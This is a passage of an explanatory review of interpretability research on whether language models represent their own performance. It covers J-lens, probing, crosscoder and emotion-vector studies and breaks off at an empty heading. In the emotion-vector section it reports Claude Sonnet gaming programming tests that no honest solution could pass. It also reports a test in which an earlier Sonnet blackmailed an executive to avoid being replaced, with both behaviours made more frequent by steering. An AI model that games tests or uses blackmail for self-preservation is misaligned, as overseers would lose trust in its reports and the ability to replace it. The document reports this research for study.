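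The experiment is more useful as a warning against reading outputs alone, because a person who saw only the finished answer would usually see an argument for a choice, with no sign of the conflict in the model's activations. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, call this evidence striking but caution that representing something as bad is different from feeling bad about it. They point out that the J-space consists of concepts that have words, while human pain and emotion seem to involve more than thinking in words.

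### Playing another character

The third experiment on self-monitoring concerns departures from the model's usual character. Gurnee and colleagues compared conversations in three settings. In the first, the system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message) identified the assistant as Claude. In the second, it assigned the model one of 40 characters, such as a demon, a parent or a poet. The third used 12 long conversations in which the assistant's behaviour gradually moved away from Claude's. A different base model wrote these conversations, so Sonnet was reading behaviour it hadn't produced.

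The researchers read the J-lens list at the "Assistant" token, which marks the start of each assistant turn. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the roleplay and drifting conversations, but not when the assistant was Claude. Neither word ever ranked highly in the base model on the same conversations. The conversations didn't contain "disclaimer" and rarely contained "fiction", so the lens was not just repeating words from the text.

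The default setting shows that these words don't appear at the start of every answer, and the drifting conversations show that they can appear without an instruction to play a character. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model represents the answer it is about to give as a departure from what it would normally say.

A simpler explanation is that the model represents the conversation as fiction. That would be accurate when a demon is speaking, and it requires no comparison with Claude's usual behaviour. The drifting conversations don't rule this out, because another model wrote them and they may have seemed artificial. In a separate safety test, "fictional" also appeared on the list when Sonnet read a staged blackmail scenario.

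Researchers could distinguish the explanations by having the model play a fictional character who behaves exactly as Claude would, and comparing the result with a nonfictional conversation in which the assistant behaves unlike Claude. If the model is recognising fiction, the first should produce "fictional". If it is recognising a departure from its usual character, the second should.

Roleplay isn't usually a failure, since a model that plays a cynic when instructed to is doing its task correctly. Of the conversations tested, the drifting ones come closest to poor performance, because the assistant gradually stops behaving as its developers intended.

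### Reactions while the user is still speaking

Post-training also changes when the Assistant's reactions appear. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens list at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. The post-trained model's list included "safe" and "safely" when the dose was a standard 1,000 milligrams, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was a dangerous overdose of 8,000 milligrams. At both doses, the base model's list had words such as "pain", "now" and "feels", which relate to the sentence itself.

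Three small sets of prompts gave similar results. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, and the researchers looked for words such as "sorry" and "grief". In ten, the user described a hazard without recognising it, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. In seven, the user asked the model to think of an item from a category without revealing it yet, and the researchers looked for the item the model later named. In all three sets, the relevant words generally ranked much higher in the post-trained model while the models were still reading the user's message. Once the models began to answer, the words ranked highly in both.

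The base model therefore has the concepts and can use them in a reply. Post-training mainly changes when the model uses them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a base model's activations on the user's message mostly serve to predict what the user will write next. A post-trained model no longer needs to make these predictions and can use the same activations to prepare its reply. Butlin and colleagues describe this change as post-training drawing the model towards one persisting point of view.

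These are reactions to the user's situation, so they aren't performance signals. But they suggest another reading of the thought-suppression result. The base model might encode its failure, with the word "fail" entering the J-space only when the model has to describe what happened. To test this, researchers could let both models finish the sentence, ask "Did you manage not to think about it?", and compare the J-lens lists before and after the question. A large increase in failure-related words in the base model's lists would suggest that post-training mostly makes the assessment appear earlier.

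The sets are also small, and the researchers chose the reaction words for the first two, which could have introduced bias. The withheld answers are the least open to this bias because the model's later answer determined which word to look for, but there were only seven of them.

All these comparisons are between a production model and its base, so they measure the effect of Anthropic's whole post-training pipeline. They can't isolate which stage produced the failure words, whether human feedback, supervised fine-tuning or another. The paper compares separate stages of training only in a model that researchers deliberately made misaligned.

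### What open models show so far

Outside researchers can't inspect Sonnet's activations, so independent tests have to use open models. One of the invited commentators, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, worked with two colleagues to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports that the core claims held up, but the detailed results were mixed:

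| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive effect |
| Getting the model to hold a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping hidden steps in multilingual tasks | Replicated |
| Finding hidden steps in questions that combine two facts | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better |
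| Finding hidden steps in poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda thinks the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from Qwen being a weaker model. The result on combining facts illustrates a risk of swapping vectors. If "France" and "Paris" have similar vectors, swapping one may partly swap the other, which can make it look as if the model took an intermediate step when it didn't.

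The second row is the most relevant to thought suppression, because it suggests that instructions can bring a concept into the J-space of an open model too. None of the replications Nanda lists looks for "fail" or "damn", or compares a base model with its post-trained version, so they provide some independent confirmation of the J-lens but not of the self-monitoring results.

The same team found a possible signal of a different kind of difficulty. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and four of these, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", tended to appear on the J-lens list after ambiguous text such as lines of poetry, crossword clues and gibberish. The tokens became much less common when the researchers added text that clarified the meaning.

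Steering away from these tokens also changed some answers. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat". After steering, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Across puns, rhymes and other wordplay, steering made Qwen less likely to identify the kind of text it was given, even though the researchers counted only coherent answers on the right topic.

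This could signal that the model hasn't yet understood something, which would help it decide when to look for another meaning. Nanda presents this as preliminary. The tests used only two prompts of each kind, removing the tokens had little effect, and steering may have damaged the model more generally. The tokens could also represent how ambiguous the text is for any reader, just as a forecast of failure may represent a question's general difficulty. Comparing ambiguous sentences that Qwen understands with equally ambiguous ones that it misreads would help distinguish misunderstanding from ambiguity.

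An independent experimenter also informally claims that even small base models have a workspace of this kind. The experimenter tested five models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters by swapping the hidden step in two-step questions. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the swap changed the answer to the expected one on 18 of the 37 questions the model had originally answered correctly. In the post-trained version of the same model, it did so on 11 of 28. In two older GPT-2 models, the swap failed in all 22 attempts. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* also reports a negative result for that family.

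The Qwen3 numbers are too small to show which version responds better to the swap, but they are consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space exists before post-training. They don't measure self-monitoring, because a base model could use "spider" as a hidden step towards "8" without representing whether its answer is right.

Repeating the thought-suppression experiment on open models should be fairly easy. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* demonstration lets people examine an open Qwen model, and Nanda's team needed only 25 short prompts to fit its main lens. Some developers publish a model's base version and checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Running the same 40 concepts through each checkpoint would show when the failure words become common. Because Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives, it would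 be best to choose the failure words before looking at the results.

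## How much of the difference comes from the chat format?

Researchers usually place their probes at the tokens that end the user's turn or open the assistant's. A chat model starts its reply there, so information about the question is useful at that position. It is less useful there when a base model processes the same question on a web page, because the next text might be an answer, another question or an advertisement. The base model may therefore already hold the same information elsewhere, and chat training may only gather it at these tokens. A probe at the end of the prompt would then become much more accurate, even though the network as a whole contained no more information about whether it would answer correctly.

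### Before the first answer token

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5 and Llama 3 models in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They trained probes on activations from just before the first answer token to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. The probes' AUROC was 0.61 to 0.87 for the instruct models and 0.50 to 0.63 for the Llama base models.

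Those figures leave out the Qwen base models, which did much better. The table gives the Qwen results for last-layer probes, before and after the model wrote one token.

| Qwen3.5 model | Instruct, before | Instruct, after | Base, before | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.637 | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.610 |
| 2B | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.771 |
| 4B | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.750 | 0.784 |
| 9B | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.843 |

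Before the first token, the instruct models lead by only 0.025 on average, and the 9B base model is slightly ahead of its instruct version. Halfway through the network, the average lead is 0.12, but it falls to about 0.05 if we use the best of the four layers listed for each model. So part of the difference in Qwen comes from which layer holds the information.

Base models also gained more from writing one token, 0.030 on average compared with 0.005 for the instruct models. We would expect this if base models gather the information later. But most of the gain comes from the 2B model, and the other three base models gained only about 0.014 on average.

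Yeom and colleagues don't say whether they used a chat template, so their results can't separate the effect of the template's tokens from the effects of the rest of post-training.

### A small gap inside, a large gap at the output

In their main text, Yeom and colleagues report that the probes did better on instruct models than on base models by an average of 0.08, which is more than the Qwen results in the table imply. The average lead was 0.29 when they instead used the probability the model's output gives to the correct option. That probability had an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999 in instruct models and 0.558 to 0.748 in base models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the activations somewhat, but changes how the model turns them into an output much more.

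However, the two leads measure different things. The probe has a harder task because, unlike the score, it isn't given the correct option. Suppose that option is C. If an instruct model writes its chosen letter immediately and gives C a probability above 0.5, its most likely answer is C, so the score will almost always separate that model's right answers from its wrong ones. A base model may write a line break first, in which case the probabilities at that point predict poorly which letter it will write later. On short factual questions, the 2B and 4B Qwen base models gave a line break a probability of at least 93%. Much of the 0.29 lead could therefore reflect when the model answers.

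Yeom and colleagues reject output formatting as the whole explanation because the instruct models lead at nearly every layer, and by the most in the middle ones. If post-training changed only the form of the answer, the difference should appear mainly near the end of the network. This is a good argument against the idea that post-training changes only which token the model writes first, but it doesn't count against gathering, which could easily happen in the middle layers.

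Another of their measurements fits gathering well. A network uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Just before the answer, the question's share of last-layer attention was on average 0.09 larger in the instruct models than in the base models.

### How firmly the model has settled on an answer

Instruct models also differ in how much probability they concentrate on one answer. Yeom and colleagues measured the total probability of all the first tokens that could begin a correct answer:

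*P_mass = Σ P(v | question), summed over every such token v*

In one example, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave acceptable first tokens a total probability of about 0.5, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". But the most likely token was "Mos", at 0.312, so the model began a wrong answer.

In instruct models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16% to 47% of wrong answers came with a P_mass of at least 0.2. In about four fifths of these cases, the model's first token fitted the right answer but the rest did not, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" for Adam Smith. Since many names begin with "Adam", a P_mass this high does not always mean that the model had the right answer available. The share of wrong answers with a P_mass of at least 0.2 was about the same in the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B, at 42% and 41%.

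The models differed more in the remaining cases, where the first token was already wrong. In Qwen instruct models, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stayed near 0.30. An instruct model's answer may therefore be largely fixed when the prompt ends, which would give a probe more information about that answer. The probe could learn which answers tend to be wrong, or how much probability the model gives one, without detecting any assessment of the answer.

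### When the answer itself supplies the evidence

Probes performed near chance in the Llama base models, yet the hallucination neurons predicted false answers in every base model tested. This may be because the neurons were read while the model was writing its answer, whereas the probes used activations from before the answer. Suppose a base model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney". At the last token before the answer, its activations may mostly help predict a line break. At "Sydney", the network can combine the question with a particular answer, and a mismatch between them can affect the activations.

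After writing one token, a base model may not have started its answer. If the token is a line break, there is still no answer to assess, which could explain why most of the Qwen base models gained so little. It would be better to compare the models at the first token of the answer, wherever it occurs.

The hallucination-neuron study also had an easier task because it left out questions on which a model was nearly undecided, whereas Yeom and colleagues kept them.

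A base model's internal representations can also predict its performance before it answers, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems. The near-chance result may therefore be specific to the Llama models, the multiple-choice questions or the prompts.

Evidence from code is harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a feature extracted from a base model predicted incorrect programs in both that model, with an F1 score of 0.821, and its instruction-tuned version, with a score of 0.772. F1 combines the share of error predictions that are correct with the share of errors caught. The base model failed 70.1% of the benchmark's problems and the tuned model 61.6%. If the test had the same failure rates, always predicting failure would score 0.824 and 0.762. The feature may persist through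 post-training, but these scores don't show that it detects errors well.

### Task preferences read at different tokens

The gathering hypothesis came up in a discussion of preferences, which differ from performance. A model might choose to write a poem over a proof and still be better at proofs. But the problem of where to read the activations is the same for both.

In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026), Oscar Gilg offered the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it chose to complete. Gilg then gave each task a score *μ* such that

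*P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)*

where Φ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 84%. Linear probes learned to predict these scores from activations recorded while a model read one task on its own.

The main test trained the probes on all but one of 12 topics and tested them on the topic left out. The probes' predictions had a correlation with the model's preferences of 0.82 using the instruct model's activations, 0.63 using the base model's and 0.35 using a small text-embedding model, which represents only the wording of the task. The largest gaps between the instruct and base models were on harmful requests and other sensitive topics, and on mathematics and code.

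A commenter asked whether it was fair to read the base model at a turn-boundary token it had never been trained on. Gilg replied that the probes read the instruct model at the token that opens the assistant's turn and the base model at the last token of the prompt. This avoids the unfamiliar token, but the comparison then changes both the model and the position. Gilg planned to try averaging activations over the whole prompt, but pointed out that even if the instruct model did better on that test, this wouldn't rule out the "more mundane explanation" that post-training teaches it to aggregate information at the turn boundary.

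The comparison had two other weaknesses. First, the text-embedding model was small. After another comment, Gilg replaced it with one of 8 billion parameters, which scored almost as high as the base model. So the base model's activations predicted preferences little better than a good representation of the text. Second, the preferences came from the instruct model's choices, so the base model's probe was predicting another model's preferences. That might give the instruct model an advantage even with the same tokens in both models.

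### What the turn boundary contains

A follow-up paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), tested the instruct model by comparing three tokens at the turn boundary with the average over the task's own tokens. The three boundary tokens gave nearly identical results, with correlations within 0.01 of each other, and the average did visibly worse. We would expect this if the model gathers information about the task at the turn boundary. But the paper doesn't report the same test on the base model, so the pattern could have existed before chat training.

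Another experiment tested whether the model uses what it stores at the token that ends the user's turn. Pasting the activations at that token from a run with two tasks in one order into a run with the order reversed changed the model's choice in 56.9% of cases. When this was done one layer at a time, the effect was strong only in layers 28 to 34 of 62. Edits from layer 35 onwards had almost no effect, which suggests that the model had already retrieved the choice from that token by then.

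In a smaller set of prompts, the transplant changed 84% of choices when the two tasks stayed the same and 31% when both were replaced with unrelated ones. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the token carries information about both which position to choose and which particular task to prefer. This is stronger evidence that information gathers at the token than a probe can provide, because changing the activations there changed the model's behaviour. It remains untested whether the model stores an estimate of success there in the same way.

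### Features new to chat models

If chat training moves information to the template, a comparison of features in base and chat models should find many differences at those tokens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, made this comparison in Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is a network trained to reconstruct the activations of two models from one shared list of features:

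*h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base*

*h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + b_chat*

Feature *j* has the same strength *fⱼ* in both models but its own direction *dⱼ* in each. The vector *b* is constant. If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature contributes only to the chat model, and the researchers call it chat-only.

The usual training method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model uses the feature weakly. It can also split a feature that both models share into separate base and chat versions. Either error can make a shared feature look chat-only. In tests, many of the chat-only features found by this method also helped explain the base model's activations. Keeping a limited number of the strongest features, instead of penalising their length, largely fixed the problem.

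With the better method, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. The chat-only features included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and the limits of its knowledge. The features for false statements and knowledge limits are the closest to performance signals, but the false statements are the user's, and none of the tests measured whether these features predict the model's own errors.

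Minder and colleagues tested how much the template tokens matter by feeding the base model's middle-layer activations into the rest of the chat model, then restoring the chat model's own activations at the template tokens only. Over the first nine answer tokens they measured, this closed at least as much of the gap between the hybrid model's predictions and the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of their selected features, which had closed about 50%. Much of the chat behaviour therefore depends on activations at the template tokens. But base models process these tokens poorly, so part of the improvement may come from repairing activations that the unfamiliar template had disrupted.

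The crosscoder can't show whether the information is new. Minder and colleagues say they can't distinguish new features from existing ones that became active in different places. A related post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, explains that a crosscoder will learn a separate chat-specific feature when the chat model reuses an old one in a new context. An existing signal that moved to the turn boundary could therefore look new.

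### Using the same format in both models

The most obvious control is to give both models the same prompt, but using an official chat template may put the base model at a disadvantage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3 1.7B Base produced gibberish when given one. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found that Gemma 2's template often broke its base model, and used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels for both models. Worked examples in this plain format could also show the base model that an answer should come next.

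Probes can still work at tokens that are unfamiliar to a base model. In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiments, probes on base models ranked competition problems by difficulty about as well as probes on instruct models, even though both were read at chat-template tokens. Researchers therefore need to check separately for each signal whether probes on base models fail at these tokens.

Ideally, a study would test both base and instruct models with and without the template. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested three of these four conditions in eight model pairs, measuring how often models add disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". On questions about themselves, base models without the template did so in 12% of answers, instruct models without it in 36%, and instruct models with it in 53%. Training therefore raised the rate by 24 percentage points without the template, and adding the template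 raised it by another 17. The study didn't test base models with the template, so we don't know whether the template would have any effect without chat training.

Confidence seems to depend less on the chat template than disclaimers do, and disclaimers are not signals of performance. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, most of the rise in calibration error from base to instruct models appeared even without the template. But removing the template from a finished chat model doesn't undo what the model learned while training with it, so the model may still gather information at the end of a plain question.

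### Testing more than one position

A second control would be to fit a separate probe at every position in both models, including the last word of the question, each boundary token and the first token of the answer, and another on the average over the whole prompt. If chat training only changes the position where the information appears, probes at other positions in the base model should be as accurate as those in the chat model. An average could miss information that is strong at only one token, so a fair comparison should choose the best position and layer for each model on one set of questions and test them on another.

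Prompt wording also affects what a probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model to judge a statement changed the direction that separated true statements from false ones. One prompt ended with a full stop and the other with a colon, so the researchers repeated the test with a full stop in both and got consistent results. Matching the final token in the same way could show whether a difference between base and chat models depends on that token.

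Even at the best position, a chat model's activations might just summarize the question better. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared activation probes with predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. Before Qwen3 1.7B answered, its activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less on the paper's main question set. On samples from two other sets, Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 21 to 25 points, 5.7 and 2.2 times as much as Qwen's on the same sets.

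The Llama and Qwen models are both chat models with templates, so a turn boundary alone isn't enough to produce a strong forecast. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while Qwen's developers describe no such stage. That training could have strengthened Llama's signal, but Kazei tested no base models, and the two families differ in many other ways.

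Another check, raised in the discussion of Gilg's work, is to use one model's activations to predict the other's results. If the chat model's activations predicted the base model's failures as well as the chat model's own, the chat model's advantage would probably come from a better representation of the question. If they predicted the chat model's failures better, they would contain information specific to that model.

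### Training on the format alone

The most direct control would teach a base model the chat format and as little else as possible. A researcher could sample the base model's own answers to ordinary questions, put them in a chat template without filtering for correctness, and fine-tune the model on them. The model would learn what the template means and that an answer follows it, but the examples would give it no new information about which answers are right.

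Earlier findings suggest that training a model on format alone could reproduce much of what ordinary instruction tuning does. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarizes these findings as showing that instruction tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the untuned model. However, none of the studies in this section trained a model on format alone and then probed it for signs of its own errors.

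The three main controls would give different results depending on what post-training does:

| Control | Chat training only gathers existing information | Other training strengthens the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Same plain-text format with worked examples | The base model catches up if the examples prompt it to gather information | The instruct model stays ahead |
| Best position chosen for each model | The base model catches up | The instruct model stays ahead |
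| Base model fine-tuned on format alone | Probes at the turn boundary match those on the instruct model | Probes improve little, or only part of the way |

Format training would still combine two changes, the new tokens and the habit of answering immediately. A second version could train the model to answer immediately in plain text, without the template. If probes improved as much in this version as with the template, the habit alone would be enough to explain the gathering. If neither version matched the instruct model, probing checkpoints from the later stages of post-training could show where the rest of the difference arose.

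## How much is imitation of human commentary?

The chat format may explain where in a prompt a performance signal appears, but it doesn't explain why a model would represent success or failure at all. Human writing could, because it includes programmers posting that they have been stuck on the same bug for hours, students describing their relief when a proof finally works, and people apologising for mistakes they are ashamed of. To predict such text, a base model has to learn what people tend to do when an attempt goes wrong, such as rechecking the last step, cutting corners or giving up.

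When an AI assistant's program has failed its tests four times, the transcript looks much like a forum post by a frustrated programmer. The internal activity that helps a base model predict such posts could therefore also appear in the assistant, even if its developers never rewarded or demonstrated it.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea into a general account of AI assistants. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In one of their examples, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model has him give her a lukewarm reference, which requires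 some representation of his motives.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start expressing a wish to harm people, because someone who plants vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious. This change disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code. By the same logic, training on careful, self-correcting solutions could select a character who notices mistakes, and with it the internal activity the base model already used to represent such people.

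Marks and colleagues also point to emotional language that seems to hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes writes as if it is panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tends to be worse when it does. Rewarding the model for playing well seems unlikely to produce this habit. They also know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards emotional expression.

Some of the evidence comes from models' internal representations. Features extracted from a base model usually still work in its post-trained version. A direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters also exists in base models, where it seems to represent people who resemble the Assistant.

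Marks and colleagues warn that post-training creates some new representations, and that these may be harder to interpret than reused ones. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones and overestimate how common they are. A performance signal that reward created from scratch might not correspond to any human emotion, in which case a search based on emotion words would miss it.

It would help to compare today's assistants with one that had never learned from human commentary, but no such assistant is available. Anthropic says in its short introduction to the *persona selection model* that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like.

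### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses both for fictional characters and for the Assistant. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Sonnet write 12 stories about each emotion on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told Sonnet not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and physical sensations.

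The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion *e* is

*v_e = mean(h | stories about e) − mean(h | stories about all the emotions)*

Some of what these vectors picked up had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the directions that accounted for half the variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues and removed them from the vectors.

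The vectors come from stories about invented people, with no labels for whether the model itself succeeded at anything. If the "desperate" vector becomes active when the Assistant's code fails, the model is probably reusing a representation it also applies to characters. However, the model had already finished post-training when it processed the stories, so this reuse alone can't show that the vectors existed before post-training.

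### Reactions during training tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues applied some of the vectors to transcripts from Sonnet's own reinforcement learning and examined the transcripts with the highest readings. The "frustrated" vector was active when the model used a graphical interface that didn't respond as expected. In one case, the task called for periods after list numbers, but the numbers appeared without them.

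The "panicked" vector was active when an interface was stuck or the data seemed contradictory. In one transcript, the model had counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20. In another, it was supposed to make a user a moderator but found that the user didn't exist. The "hysterical" vector was active when the model kept rechecking its work, as when it announced an "absolutely final" answer of 22 words and then decided to look again.

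These are hand-picked cases. Most of the high readings came from text where emotion was part of the task, such as roleplay, or from material in the prompt. The model had also written "Oh no!" when the search found nobody, so the vector may have responded partly to that phrase. The list example is better evidence, because the model's comments there were matter-of-fact. But the researchers don't report how often the same vectors are active on tasks that are going well, so we can't judge from these examples how reliably the vectors indicate failure.

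### Desperation and failing tests

One of the study's examples tracks the "desperate" vector while Sonnet works on a programming task it couldn't complete honestly. The task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but one test required the function to process 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function took about five times as long. The test lists all happened to be evenly spaced sequences, such as 1, 2, 3, which a simple formula can add up almost instantly.

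The vector's reading was low during Sonnet's first attempt. It rose when the tests failed and kept rising with each further failure. It peaked around the point where the model considered detecting evenly spaced lists and using the formula. The reading fell when this shortcut passed the tests, rose partway back while the model double-checked the solution, and then fell again.

The failures appeared in the transcript, so the model didn't have to detect them itself. Its reaction is therefore weaker evidence of self-assessment than a reaction to an error that nobody had pointed out. The example is also a single transcript, which grew longer as the failures accumulated.

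Steering gives better evidence that the vector affects behavior. The researchers used seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often the model gamed the tests. At the strongest settings, they added or subtracted a vector a tenth as large as a typical activation. The model gamed the tests about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with rates of about 65% when subtracted and 10% when added.

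On the list task, the model normally cheated in 30% of attempts. Steering at half the maximum strength was enough to raise this to 100% or lower it to 0%, depending on the direction. One steered solution checked only about ten numbers before treating the whole list as evenly spaced, so it would silently give wrong answers for many real lists.

The steering wasn't always visible in the text. Subtracting "calm" produced output with capitals and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat. When "desperate" was added, the model's reasoning could look composed and methodical even though it cheated just as often. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation might reduce this behaviour.

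These experiments don't show how much the vector, at its ordinary levels, contributes to cheating. But the type of emotion seems to matter, which supports the idea that the model draws on human behaviour. In a test where an earlier version of Sonnet could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered it. This fits human stories, in which sad people often withdraw and desperate people take risks. A single scale from success to failure, like the value axis that Jiang and colleagues built from game scores, would probably put sadness and desperation on the same side, so it wouldn't easily explain their opposite effects.

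### The same vectors in the base model

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to Sonnet and its base model to see what post-training had changed. They used neutral questions and emotionally challenging ones, such as how the Assistant feels about the possibility that Anthropic will retire it. They took readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

Across the emotions, the two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training increased the Assistant's readings for restrained, low-arousal emotions, such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lowered those for outgoing ones, such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful".

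The replies changed in a similar way. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained model wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that training discouraged both flattery and hostility.

The shift was similar on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 between the changes. This looks more like a change in the Assistant's general tone than a new ability to register failure. The study did not compare the two models on the programming tasks, so it doesn't show whether "desperate" would also rise in the base model as tests fail.

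The comparison also depends on each vector meaning the same thing in both models. According to Anthropic's summary, the vectors are inherited from pretraining, and post-training shapes when they become active. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't rebuild the vectors from the base model's activations.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted 171 emotion vectors from a different base model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The vectors varied most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet. A model can therefore organise emotions in this way without any training as an assistant. The correlation was already 0.48 before the network's first layer,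 where the network has not yet combined any words, so some of this organisation comes from vocabulary alone.

It is less clear that Gemma's vectors respond to situations. Hollowell tested them on 12 messages that implied an emotion without naming it. In Sonnet, for instance, a message from a user whose dog had died activated the "sad" vector. In Gemma, the expected emotion didn't rank first for any of the 12 messages. After Hollowell corrected for each vector's usual level, the expected emotion ranked in the top 15 for all of them. However, Hollowell chose this correction after the first test had failed and treats the result only as a clue. Hollowell also took the readings at the end of the user's message, where Sonnet's emotion readings had predicted its reply less well than readings at the colon after "Assistant".

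Post-training may also reorganise the representations of emotion that a model learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measured how clearly activations separate into groups by emotion, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are fully separate. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score rose from 0.044 in the base version to 0.091 in the instruction-tuned version. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it fell from 0.089 to 0.038. All four scores are low, and the opposite changes suggest the effect depends on the model family or how its developer trained it.

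### Post-training can amplify distress or reduce it

Differences between developers are easier to see in what models write. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave assistants unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model scored the assistants' frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or higher more than 70% of the time. In one reply, it wrote that it was "clearly failing spectacularly". Each model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families scored 5 or higher less than 1% of the time.

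To find out where Gemma's frustration came from, the researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Base models don't reliably reply to chat prompts, so the researchers had Claude reword Gemma's frustrated replies, then cut the replies short and let each model continue them. When they cut the replies to puzzles after 20 tokens, 6% of instruction-tuned Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2% for base Gemma and none for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo.

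The three base models showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Pretraining seems to supply the ability to write like a person in distress, and post-training changes how often the Assistant does so. The researchers had no checkpoints from between the stages of post-training, so they couldn't identify which stage caused the changes.

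They then used DPO to train Gemma to prefer calm replies. They paired 280 of its frustrated replies with calm replies it had also written to the same puzzles. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across their tests. DPO was developed for human feedback, but no human rated these pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm conversations failed to reduce the frustration, which shows that imitating the desired text isn't always enough.

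DPO seems to have changed more than the model's wording, because signs of negative emotion in its middle layers also weakened, even when it read frustrated replies. But the model could still produce highly frustrated text. When the researchers had it continue an extremely frustrated reply from near the end, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated, about the same share as for the base model.

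This also shows why frustration is a poor measure of performance. The puzzles were still impossible after the training, so the calmer model failed at them just as often.

### Whose emotion is it?

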